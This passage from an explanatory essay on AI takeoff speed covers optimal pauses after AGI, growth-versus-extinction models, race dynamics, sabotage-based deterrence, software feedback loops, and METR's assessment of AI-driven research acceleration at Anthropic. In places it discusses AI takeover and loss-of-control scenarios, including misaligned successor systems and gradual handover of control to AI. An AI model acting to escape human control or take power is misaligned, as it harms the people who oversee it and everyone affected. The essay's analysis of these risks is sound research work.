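At those rates, the first 3.6 months would remove about 30 percent of the remaining risk. At the pre-AGI rate of 5 percent a year, the same reduction would take seven years. The value of time during takeoff, written earlier as *v*, would be about 23. Bostrom assumed these rates, though, so they illustrate his argument but aren't evidence for it.

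Suppose AGI is five years away and safety research cuts the risk by 5 percent a year until then. The best pause after AGI is about nine months if today's risk is 20 percent, 1.3 years if it is 50 percent and five years if it is 95 percent. If a planner could also bring AGI forward, the best plan for a 50 percent risk, which Bostrom summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", would be to skip the five-year wait and then pause for 1.3 years.

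A planner who can test the system should use the results, as they come in, to decide when to launch. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the risk at launch from 15 to 11.5 percent. In another, it shortens the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and slightly raises the risk.

Bostrom doesn't present any of this as a policy recommendation, and he lists many ways a pause could backfire. If it came too early and seemed pointless, people might refuse to pause later. An exemption for national security could push development into the military. A temporary halt might turn into a permanent ban.

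### Who counts, and who gets a say

All these results count only people alive now. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that this leaves out future generations, whose interests Bostrom's earlier work emphasised. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept anything like these gambles in exchange for a very long life. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence.

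In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said that, all things considered, he wouldn't endorse a view that counts only existing people, but that it could be one part of a more plausible view. That seems a fair defence of the exercise, but it also means the waiting times aren't an overall verdict.

The question of consent is harder to set aside because people's interests differ. Bostrom acknowledges that the old, the sick and the poor generally have more to gain from an early launch than the young and comfortable. A policy that gives extra weight to the worst off would probably launch sooner, but it would impose a risk of death on many people who would be better off waiting.

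### What growth is worth

Superintelligence might also make people vastly richer. The economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction that would justify. In the first model of Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year but brings a 1 percent chance of extinction for each year of use. People should keep using it until

value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption = growth rate ÷ yearly extinction risk.

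The right-hand side is 10. The left-hand side is about 6 in the United States today, because Jones values a year of life at about $250,000 and consumption per person is about $40,000. As people get richer, a year of life becomes more valuable relative to extra consumption, and eventually further growth isn't worth the danger.

How soon that happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. When γ is 1, doubling a person's consumption adds the same amount to their wellbeing however rich they are. People should then use the AI for 40 years, multiplying their consumption by 55 and accepting a one in three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, consumption can raise wellbeing only up to a ceiling, and people should use the AI for only 4.5 years, with a total risk of 4 percent. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, the right-hand side starts below 6 and nobody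 should use the AI at all, for either value of γ. Jones says he made up both risk figures to illustrate the tradeoff.

In his second model, people take the whole risk at once when they adopt the AI. The table shows the highest chance of extinction they should accept.

| γ | Growth of 10% a year | Immediate infinite consumption | Growth of 10% a year and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
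| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, halving the death rate justifies a large risk of extinction, while even infinite wealth justifies only a small one. This is because wellbeing from consumption approaches a ceiling, whereas longer lives can directly offset the risk of extinction, since both affect survival. If γ is at least 2, accepting a risk much above 5 percent therefore requires expecting large medical gains as well as abundance.

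Jones mainly compares using AI with never using it, so his thresholds don't show that anyone should hurry. Accepting a 29 percent risk might be better than giving up longer lives forever, but it would still be a terrible choice if ten years of safety research would reduce the risk to 5 percent. Jones notes that it may be best to wait until the risk stops falling. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma'*, extended the model to allow pauses. In August 2025, after correcting an error in his code, he found that a pause was the best choice under some assumptions.

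Jones also treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Many people think the risk of extinction is worse, and they would accept less of it.

### Exposure to other catastrophes

A world without superintelligence still faces pandemics, nuclear war and dangerous new technologies. If superintelligence could protect people from these, every year of delay would add to the danger. This argument can appeal even to someone who cares mainly about future generations, because these catastrophes might wipe them out too.

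*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) compares the yearly risk from other sources with the one-time risk of launching AGI. In the model, the best time to launch is when another year of safety research would raise the chance of a successful launch, in relative terms, by no more than that year's risk from everything else. Binder was surprised by how easily an AI risk of a few percent could be a reasonable gamble.

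Suppose, using invented numbers, that the risk from AI is 20 percent today and falls by a tenth each year. If other catastrophes carry a 1 percent chance of extinction per year, the best wait is about eight years, which lowers the risk from AI to just under 9 percent. If they carry only a 0.1 percent chance, the best wait is 29 years, and the remaining risk from AI is just under 1 percent. The danger from other catastrophes therefore supports hurrying only if it is quite large every year, or if safety research is making very little difference. With the same risk from AI, Bostrom's model for people now alive gives a best wait of eight months.

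Bostrom thinks the world could become more dangerous just as AGI arrives, because specialised AI may help people make biological weapons or fight with huge swarms of drones. In his five-year example with a 20 percent risk, if the death rate after AGI is doubled, the best pause shortens from about nine months to less than four. But governments could also respond by restricting the specialised systems.

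The argument assumes that a successful launch would end most of the exposure to risk. The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt this in *Against racing to AGI*. They point out that people could still misuse an aligned AGI years later, or that competition could push them to gradually hand over control to AI systems. A more powerful system might also turn out to be misaligned even if the first one behaved well.

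### Winning first and slowing down later

Many people who accept that AGI is dangerous still want their own side to build it first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum identify four assumptions behind this view:

- developers can build AGI soon;
- whoever controls it first will gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate everyone else;
- a country's security depends on who gets that advantage;
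- some rival is already racing or probably will.

In the more cautious version, the winner would then use its lead to slow down and make its systems safe. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. He also warns that leads now amount to "a small number of months".

A lead of that size could still be useful. At the rates Bostrom assumes, a seven-month pause beginning when AGI arrives would remove about 36 percent of the remaining risk, compared with 48 percent for a pause of 1.3 years. But the leader would have to use its whole lead to get the 36 percent reduction, and the calculation assumes that it knows how far behind its rivals are. A leader that needed several years to make its system safe would have to persuade its rivals to pause too.

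A leader would probably need to be much more than one step ahead to dominate its rivals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see no reason to expect that any single step in capability would give an AI decisive power over systems one step behind. The leader might have to be at level 30 when its rivals are at level 15. Even then, military strength may depend on large numbers of weapons, which take time to manufacture.

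Followers can also catch up by stealing the leader's model. On a five-level scale of cybersecurity, AI companies generally reach level 2 or 3, while keeping out a determined and well-resourced state requires level 5. A rival that stole the model could erase the lead overnight if it had the chips and skill to run and improve it.

The lead would grow if AI began rapidly improving itself. Ord explains in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* that a laboratory one year behind stays about one year behind while progress is steady. But if progress speeds up sharply, the first laboratory to reach that point could soon be many years' worth of progress ahead.

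But the leader gets that advantage only if it keeps going. If it stops to make its system safe, a rival seven months behind will reach the same point seven months later, so the leader can't use those months for both safety and dominance. Keeping going also increases the risk that the leader loses control of its AI, in which case its side gains nothing.

### Whether racing is in anyone's interest

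Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum go further and argue that racing is against the interests of even the country most likely to win. Solving alignment would remove only one of the dangers they describe. AI could make nuclear war more likely by helping a country locate its enemy's submarines and missiles, or by leaving commanders less time to think. Laws and treaties that might reduce such dangers take time to negotiate, and a race would shorten the time available.

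Racing also makes safety research less useful. Much of that research tests whether a model is dangerous, which helps only if the developer can stop when a test finds that it is. And if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study systems at each level of capability.

The two philosophers summarise the dispute with payoffs for a country and its rival. Only the order of the numbers matters.

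| What happens | Payoff according to supporters of racing | Payoff after Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's objections |
|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 | 3 |
| Only this country races | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 |

With the first set of payoffs, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that this is no longer true with the second set. But a country still never does worse by racing. If its rival holds back, it gets 3 whether or not it races, and if its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back.

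Their conclusion therefore also requires that holding back make the rival less likely to race. Suppose we take their numbers literally, and the rival has a 90 percent chance of racing if this country does. Holding back is then better only if it lowers the rival's chance of racing below 60 percent.

A country that races gives its rival reason to think it must race too. A country that holds back can offer an agreement, or threaten consequences if the rival breaks one. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought the race hadn't really begun, because governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI and researchers still moved between countries. That may already be out of date. Ord expects the United States and China to reach an agreement more easily once existing systems make the danger obvious, though he thinks an early deal to limit self-improving AI would be harder.

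Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's payoffs may also favor racing too much, because they leave out the possibility that a race's worst outcomes, such as human extinction, are worse than a rival's victory. If those outcomes are likely enough, holding back is better even when the rival is certain to race.

### Sabotage

A country that seems about to win gives its rivals a reason to attack it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) predict that states would respond to any bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. According to *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, the attacks could range from covertly degrading a training run to physically damaging the equipment.

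If this is right, a lead becomes less secure as it becomes more valuable. The leader would have to conceal its progress, protect itself against cyberattacks and missiles, or convince its rivals that it wouldn't use AI to dominate them. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) advises any American government project to plan from the start how it would use a decisive advantage without using violence, taking away its adversaries' sovereignty or provoking retaliation. Hastings-Woodhouse calls this "a very fine needle to thread" and says the project should turn to diplomacy if no such plan is possible.

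Sabotage may not be a reliable deterrent. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that states may not see one another's progress well enough. They can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm is much harder to spot. A state might miss a real breakthrough, or attack over one that never happened. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that if projects became resistant to covert sabotage, the only option left would be open military attacks, which risk nuclear escalation. They expect deterrence to slow AI for a while at most, since better methods and chips would eventually make the largest data centres unnecessary.

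Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend the proposal against its critics. They argue that measures such as making data centres more transparent and building them far from cities could turn the impulse towards sabotage into a stable arrangement. Whether or not these measures would work, a country deciding whether to race has to consider that it may be attacked as it gets close to winning.

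### A fast takeoff that disrupts less

Sarma (2017), in *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, concludes that a takeoff lasting minutes, hours or days would be less disruptive than one lasting months or years, provided developers had designed the system correctly. Sarma thinks the nuclear chain reaction, to which people often compare an intelligence explosion, is a misleading picture because takeoff speed describes how quickly the AI becomes more intelligent, not how quickly the world around it changes. A more intelligent system would also act with more information and skill.

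The argument for a fast takeoff has some merit. During a long takeoff, people would spend years with systems powerful enough to displace workers or help criminals but not wise enough to help much with the consequences. A superintelligence that shared human values could introduce new technologies gradually and warn people about problems in advance.

Sarma's argument, however, depends mainly on the assumption that the system is designed correctly, with goals that match human values and remain stable while it improves itself. He acknowledges that a slower takeoff may let people intervene if the first systems turn out to have serious flaws, and that chance to intervene is the main reason for wanting a slower takeoff.

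Suppose, with invented numbers, that a well-designed fast takeoff is worth 100, a well-designed slow one is worth 90 because of the extra disruption, and a badly designed one at either speed is worth nothing. If developers have an 80 percent chance of getting the design right in a fast takeoff, the slow one is better only if it raises that chance above about 89 percent.

Correct design wouldn't settle every human disagreement either. In Sarma's example, two people who each want an apple may have a dispute if there is only one apple, but not if there are two. A superintelligence could make many things abundant, but people would still compete for things that remain scarce, such as political power. A takeoff lasting a few days would leave almost no time to decide who should have that power.

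### Fast to AGI, or fast beyond it

Each month of delay leads to about five million deaths, whether it comes before or after AGI. If safety research is much more productive after AGI, as Bostrom assumes, people who want to prevent those deaths should generally hurry to AGI and pause there. The growth in Jones's models is not an additional reason to rush past AGI, because AI that stopped at that level might already provide much of it.

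The cautious case for winning a race also favours reaching AGI early and then pausing. Only a country trying to dominate its rivals needs to keep moving quickly after that. Sarma's argument supports moving quickly beyond AGI but gives no reason to start soon. The risk of natural pandemics or nuclear war is a reason to avoid delay both before and after AGI, while the danger from systems just below superintelligence is mainly a reason to keep the period after AGI short.

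Most pauses in Bostrom's models last from a few months to a few years, so they would lengthen takeoff without necessarily making it "slow" in the sense used here. A developer would also have to pause just when its AI has become most useful for building the next system.

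## How fast a takeoff would be if nobody slowed it

If no developer paused, the speed of takeoff would depend largely on the software feedback loop, in which AI improves AI software. Nobody can build a chip factory in a few weeks, so people who expect a very fast takeoff usually assume that most of the progress would come from better software. In the simplest model, the supply of chips is fixed, and the question is whether software progress would speed up or slow down by itself.

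### The feedback loop in numbers

Software becomes twice as efficient when it gets the same results with half the computation. Let *r* be the number of times efficiency doubles when researchers double the total research ever done. This *r* is unrelated to the one in Bostrom's formula. A low *r* means that ideas quickly get harder to find.

Suppose AI does all the research. Each time efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research goes twice as fast. But each doubling also takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the one before. Therefore

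time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last doubling = 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1).

Each doubling takes less time than the last if *r* is above 1, and more time if *r* is below 1. In the table, the first doubling is assumed to take six months.

| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for 5 doublings (32-fold gain) | Time for 10 doublings (1,024-fold gain) |
|---|---|---|---|
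| 1.5 | 0.79 times as long | 20 months | 26 months |
| 1 | the same | 30 months | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | 59 months | 27 years |

When *r* is 1.5, infinitely many doublings would fit within about 29 months. Software can't become infinitely efficient, so progress would keep accelerating until it ran into some limit that the equation leaves out.

### Experiments, data and physical trials

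One such limit is the computing power that researchers need to test their ideas. In a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45.

If the chips available for experiments stay fixed, doubling the number of AI researchers speeds up research by only about 46 percent. In the feedback equation, the ratio of each doubling time to the last then becomes 2^(1/*r* − 0.55). With *r* at 1.5, each doubling takes about 8 percent longer than the last, so progress no longer accelerates. It would accelerate only if *r* were above about 1.8.

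More efficient software could weaken this limit by reducing the compute each experiment needs. If that fell as quickly as the compute needed to run an AI researcher, the original equation would hold again. But a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so companies may have to test their ideas at a scale that grows with their best systems. Each experiment would then still need a lot of compute.

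Data could be another bottleneck. AI systems can practise on millions of mathematics and programming problems because a computer can check the answers. It's much harder to generate examples that teach a model which research projects are worth a year of work, because finding out may take a year. AI systems might therefore improve very quickly at tasks with clear answers and much more slowly at the judgement needed to run a laboratory.

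Physical trials take time too. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulated agents that make discoveries by testing one hypothesis at a time. An agent's intelligence, β, is the probability that it picks the best available hypothesis instead of choosing at random. If a fraction *q* of the hypotheses is productive, the chance of picking a productive one is

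β + (1 − β) × *q*.

When one hypothesis in ten is productive, an agent with a β of 0.9 succeeds 91 percent of the time and an agent with a β of 0.1 succeeds 19 percent of the time, so the more intelligent agent is about five times as fast. Even if productive hypotheses become much rarer, it can't be more than nine times as fast, which is the ratio of the two β values. Slow tests also delay an agent that always chooses a productive hypothesis. In Luuk's simulations, such an agent finished in 9.4 units of time when tests were quick and in 902 when each test took a hundred times as long.

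Luuk's ceiling follows partly from how he defines intelligence. A very capable scientist might also invent faster tests, run many at once or learn more from each result, but Luuk's agents can't do any of this. He also accepts that purely digital work avoids much of the delay. AI research is mostly digital, so physical trials would slow the software feedback loop less than they would slow what came after it, such as new medicines, weapons and factories.

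### METR's investigation inside Anthropic

The feedback equation can't show which case is real, and most of the relevant research happens inside companies. The most direct outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Four researchers from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. They examined test scores for released and unreleased models, records of computing power and staffing, and employee surveys, and they interviewed about 15 employees.

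One estimate is that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate wouldn't be surprising.

The main published measure of how much AI progress has sped up is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. Anthropic's models' scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain this. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered a lot in late 2025. If the pace has roughly doubled and 80 percent of that doubling comes from AI, then AI alone is making progress about 1.7 times as fast (2^0.8).

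Most of this help came from people using AI as an assistant. METR saw only some signs that AI working by itself would soon contribute more. It found no evidence that a shortage of data, computing power or new methods would stop progress in the next 12 months. It wasn't confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more.

Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that revealing what was behind the speedup could help other companies go faster, which would make the risks worse. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions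 leave the public relying on METR's judgement, especially for the 80 percent figure. METR also needs companies' permission for this kind of access.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's estimates of the acceleration range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate, depending on how METR analyses the tests, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models.

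Part of the reason may be that Anthropic used to be behind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that its score once rose 10 points a year while the industry's best score rose 14, and that Anthropic's score now rises 20. Its score is rising twice as fast as it used to, but only about 1.4 times as fast as the industry's best score did. METR lists Anthropic's unusually slow early progress among the reasons its estimate of the acceleration might be too high. The estimate might also be too low, because some growth rates have risen further in recent months.

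AI companies may be progressing faster than they say publicly. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR found that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report understated how much progress was accelerating.

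### From a doubled pace to an explosion

A doubled pace would be remarkable, but a takeoff of a few months would require the acceleration to compound. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra explains why she thinks it might. She works at METR but took no part in the investigation and hadn't seen the redacted evidence.

Cotra first works out how much AI must be helping each researcher. AI progress comes from using more computing power in training and from better methods. If better methods supply only part of the progress, they have to improve more than twice as fast to double the overall pace. They have to improve three times as fast if they account for half of normal progress, and 2.5 times as fast if they account for two thirds. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty.

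Better methods require both labour and experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so progress in methods rises with the square root of labour. Researchers would then need to be four to nine times as productive to make methods improve two to three times as fast. Because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, she raises her estimate of the productivity needed to about ten times.

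Anthropic's employees give a similar figure. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice what employees had reported with an earlier model a few months before. But this figure comes from informal polls and interviews, and people can easily misjudge how long their work would have taken without help. Cotra also describes her own estimate as very uncertain.

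Cotra says that if researchers keep getting faster, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The feedback equation can produce this result. Suppose AI does all the research, and three doublings of software efficiency that used to take a year now take six months. With *r* at 1.5, the next three doublings take three months, the three after that take six weeks, and the time keeps halving, so the whole series takes about a year.

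But if fixed computing power for experiments limits progress as it does in Greenblatt's model, the next three doublings take nearly eight months and the three after that almost ten. Both paths begin at the same doubled pace, so we can't tell from Anthropic moving twice as fast whether it will soon be moving ten times as fast.

Cotra's own argument gives a reason for caution, since researchers need more and more help from AI just to keep progress at its new rate as ideas get harder to find. Some of the productivity growth employees report might only be keeping progress at twice the old pace.

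### The forecasts of November 2026

The METR report had a large effect on forecasters at the AI Futures Project. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder was mid-2028 and his colleague Eli Lifland's was mid-2030. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead moved their timelines only slightly earlier in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, then gave a 50 percent chance that the superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029.

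By 10 November the whole team expected an AI that can replace human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that, if METR was right, AI was speeding up research five months ahead of the schedule in AI 2027, the fast-takeoff scenario that the project had published in 2025. It also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that TED-AI, an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, would arrive before 2028. If both systems arrive in 2027, they will be less than a year apart.

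Christiano, who proposed the economic test of takeoff speed and is now on OpenAI's board, was also alarmed. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him, speaking for himself, as seeing a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster kills very large numbers of people or someone or something overthrows the government. His prediction is about harm, and could come true before AI reached any particular milestone. Mother Jones calls such a short timescale an outlier even among people who worry about AI takeover, most of whom think the extreme risks are more likely a few years away.

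These warnings deserve attention, but they aren't independent of one another. Lifland and colleagues drew heavily on METR's report, and Cotra's extrapolation starts from the same doubled pace. If METR has overestimated how much of the acceleration comes from AI, these forecasts are probably too early. The AI Futures Project published quickly because it considered the subject urgent. It acknowledged that its modelling might contain errors but thought they were very unlikely to undermine its main conclusions.

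### Better AI or more chips

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks METR attributed too much of the acceleration to AI. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for *training* as the cause. But researchers also use chips to test ideas, and a company has good reason to give its researchers more chips when they become much more productive.

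Suppose methods are improving 2.5 times as fast as before. In Greenblatt's model, this requires researchers to be about 5.3 times as productive if they have no extra computing power for experiments, but only 3 times as productive if the company has doubled that computing power relative to its earlier trend.

Tadepalli estimates that AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50 percent after this correction. A rough calculation gives a similar answer. In Greenblatt's model, if labour and computing power for research grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55 percent of the speedup. Multiplying that by METR's 80 percent gives AI a share of about 44 percent.

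Part of this disagreement is about what counts as a cause. If Anthropic bought more chips for research because AI had improved, AI is indirectly responsible for the gains from those chips. But the distinction between direct and indirect gains matters for the speed of takeoff, because a company can run twice as many AI researchers soon after its software improves, whereas it has to find, pay for and power any extra chips. Acceleration that relies on a growing supply of chips is limited by how fast that supply grows.

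The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano reached a related conclusion by looking at how much companies were putting into AI development. According to *The Real World vs the Graphs* (Naam, 2026), they found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appeared to explain much of the acceleration, though they left open how much of the gain came from AI. Their result makes a purely software-driven explosion look less likely in the near term, but software could still begin to accelerate by itself later, once AI can do more of the research.

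### Success on real research tasks

The technology writer Ramez Naam objects to using benchmarks (standard tests). Many forecasts begin with METR's "time horizon", the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. At an 80 percent success rate, the time horizon rose from a few seconds in early 2020 to about four hours in early 2026.

OpenAI and Google have since published data on tasks that their own researchers gave to AI. Naam puts the 80 percent horizon on these tasks at about nine minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the AI's tools. Forecasts based on benchmark scores imply horizons 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long, or nearly nine hours, for OpenAI.

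Some of this gap comes from how people measure task length. METR uses the time a generally skilled programmer would need, while an expert who knows the project might be up to ten times as fast. If that accounted for a full factor of ten, a three- to fourfold gap would remain. Benchmarks also favour tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, whereas real research often involves unclear instructions and unfinished code.

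A constant gap would only delay the forecasts, by about 20 months if the gap is 33-fold (about five doublings) and time horizons double every four months. But Naam finds that the gap is growing. From June to October, the horizon on real tasks at OpenAI lengthened far more slowly than the benchmark trend would predict. If that continues, AI's test scores will become a steadily worse guide to how much research it can do.

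The data may also be biased in the other direction, because researchers may give AI harder tasks as it improves, which would hold down its success rate even while it became more useful. AI can also save a lot of time without being reliable. Suppose a task takes a researcher four hours, AI completes it half the time, and explaining the task and checking the answer takes 20 minutes. Trying the AI first reduces the average time to 2 hours and 20 minutes, which makes the researcher about 1.7 times as fast. So METR could be right that AI is speeding up research while Naam is right that it still fails at many long tasks.

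The two sets of evidence also come from different companies. METR studied Anthropic, which hasn't published success rates on real tasks in as much detail as OpenAI has. Naam says this makes it hard to judge Anthropic's claims and calls the company's secrecy irresponsible.

### Telling the explanations apart

Anthropic has probably sped up, although 1.4 times the industry's earlier pace may be a better guide to the frontier than twice Anthropic's own earlier pace. There is much less evidence that the acceleration will compound, which a takeoff of only a few months would require. A takeoff of about a year is therefore a serious possibility, but one heavily redacted investigation is not enough evidence to treat it as the default.

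The competing explanations predict different things about the next year or two.

| Measurement | If the software feedback loop is strong | If chips or hard-to-automate work set the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in capability scores across several companies | Rises well above twice the old rate | Levels off or falls back |
| Progress when computing power for research grows slowly | Continues to accelerate | Slows along with the computing power |
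| Time horizon on a fixed mix of real research tasks | Lengthens at least as fast as the benchmark horizon | Falls further behind it |
| Share of important research decisions that AI makes well by itself | Rises quickly | Stays low even as AI writes more of the code |

Changes in computing power for research would be the most informative, because they would give direct evidence of whether software progress can accelerate without more chips. A company could also test this deliberately by holding one research group's chips fixed for several months while giving it each new model. If the group's progress kept accelerating, that would be strong evidence for the feedback loop.

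Success rates on real tasks would help most if companies kept the mix of tasks the same from month to month, so that researchers moving on to harder tasks didn't hide the improvement. McCandlish said in November that Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis of how fast it was progressing. That analysis could include both kinds of data as ratios to an earlier month, which would reveal much less to competitors than describing the methods behind the speedup.

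## Why rival developers go faster than they would together choose

In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) take these remarks to mean that each company would rather slow down, but only if its rivals do the same.

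Two forces push a company to go faster than it would like. The first company to reach AGI may win most of the customers. And a company that speeds up puts everyone in danger but bears only part of that danger, much as a factory bears only part of the harm from its smoke.

### An early model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one of the first models of an AI race. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first AI, which works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. All the teams have the same "enmity" *e* towards one another. When *e* is 0, they don't mind who wins, and when it is 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

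Suppose capability ranges from 0 to *μ* and no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Each of *n* teams then chooses

*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1.

If *μ* and the enmity *e* are both 1, two teams take half the possible precautions and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, the chance is 80 percent. If two teams have an enmity of 0.5, they take every precaution and the chance of disaster is zero.

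Knowing how capable their rivals are can make teams more likely to cause a disaster. When *μ* and *e* are both 1 and every team has this information, the chance of disaster rises to 67 percent with two teams and 83 percent with five. A leader that knows a rival is close behind takes fewer safety precautions to stay ahead.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting the same resources among more companies shifts a larger share to speed. If the market is large enough, companies race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off.

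### A race through the takeoff

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) applies this reasoning to the takeoff. Three laboratories start at the Automated Coder and finish at TED-AI. When they race, they put 50 percent of their computing power into capability research, 5 percent into safety research and 45 percent into serving customers. Their total computing power doubles every six months.

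Capability, *F*, runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the finish, and progress follows the equation

speed of progress = research productivity × √(computing power used for research).

Because of the square root, four times as much computing power only doubles the speed. Productivity rises tenfold from start to finish because better AI helps with the research.

Safety knowledge, *S*, grows by 0.086 a month if a lab keeps 5 percent of its computing power on safety. The danger at any moment is

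λ = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × speed of progress] × e^(−*S*).

The first term, *h*, is the danger from having a system at a given level of capability, and it builds up for as long as the system exists. The second term is the danger of training a more capable system whose properties nobody knows yet. Safety knowledge reduces both, and a year of research cuts the danger at every later level of capability by about 64 percent. A slower lab therefore reaches each level with more knowledge, but it also spends more months at that level.

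Gan derives a formula for how long the takeoff lasts. If *x* is the percentage of computing power that goes to capability research, the takeoff lasts *T* months, where

2^(*T*/12) = 1 + √(50/*x*) × (2^(18/12) − 1).

The last bracket is about 1.83. If a lab cuts its research share from 50 to 25 percent, the right-hand side becomes 1 + 1.41 × 1.83, or about 3.59, and *T* is 22.1 months. Halving the share delays arrival by only about four months, because the square root reduces the effect of the cut and the lab's supply of chips keeps growing.

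### How much safety a month has to buy

A lab will accept another month of delay if that month reduces the danger enough. Gan calculates how large that reduction must be for a lab in a race and under a common rule that sets the same research share for every lab to maximize their joint payoff.

Under the common rule the only cost of waiting is that the labs receive their profits later. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, a month has to reduce the total hazard by 0.25 percent. In a race with *N* labs, the minimum is

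*N* × *r* + *κ* × (*N* − 1) × *π*,

where *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* measures how much a head start helps and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three labs this is 3 × 0.25 + 7.5 × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3 percent a month, which is 33 times the minimum under the common rule.

The first term is three times the discount rate because each lab counts only a third of the danger that its speed adds. The prize accounts for the other 7.5 percent. A lab that is a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning it, compared with 33 percent if all three are level.

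| Arrangement | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Labs choose separately, but speed doesn't help win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that can add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Making the prize independent of speed closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. But this figure depends on the order in which Gan removes the two forces. If each lab first counted all the danger from its own research while still competing for the prize, the risk would fall to 33 percent, and making the prize independent of speed would then close only 39 percent of the original gap. The average of the two figures is 65 percent. Each force strengthens the other, so it isn't possible to say exactly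 how much of the race is due to competition for the prize.

### A slow takeoff that is nearly a halt

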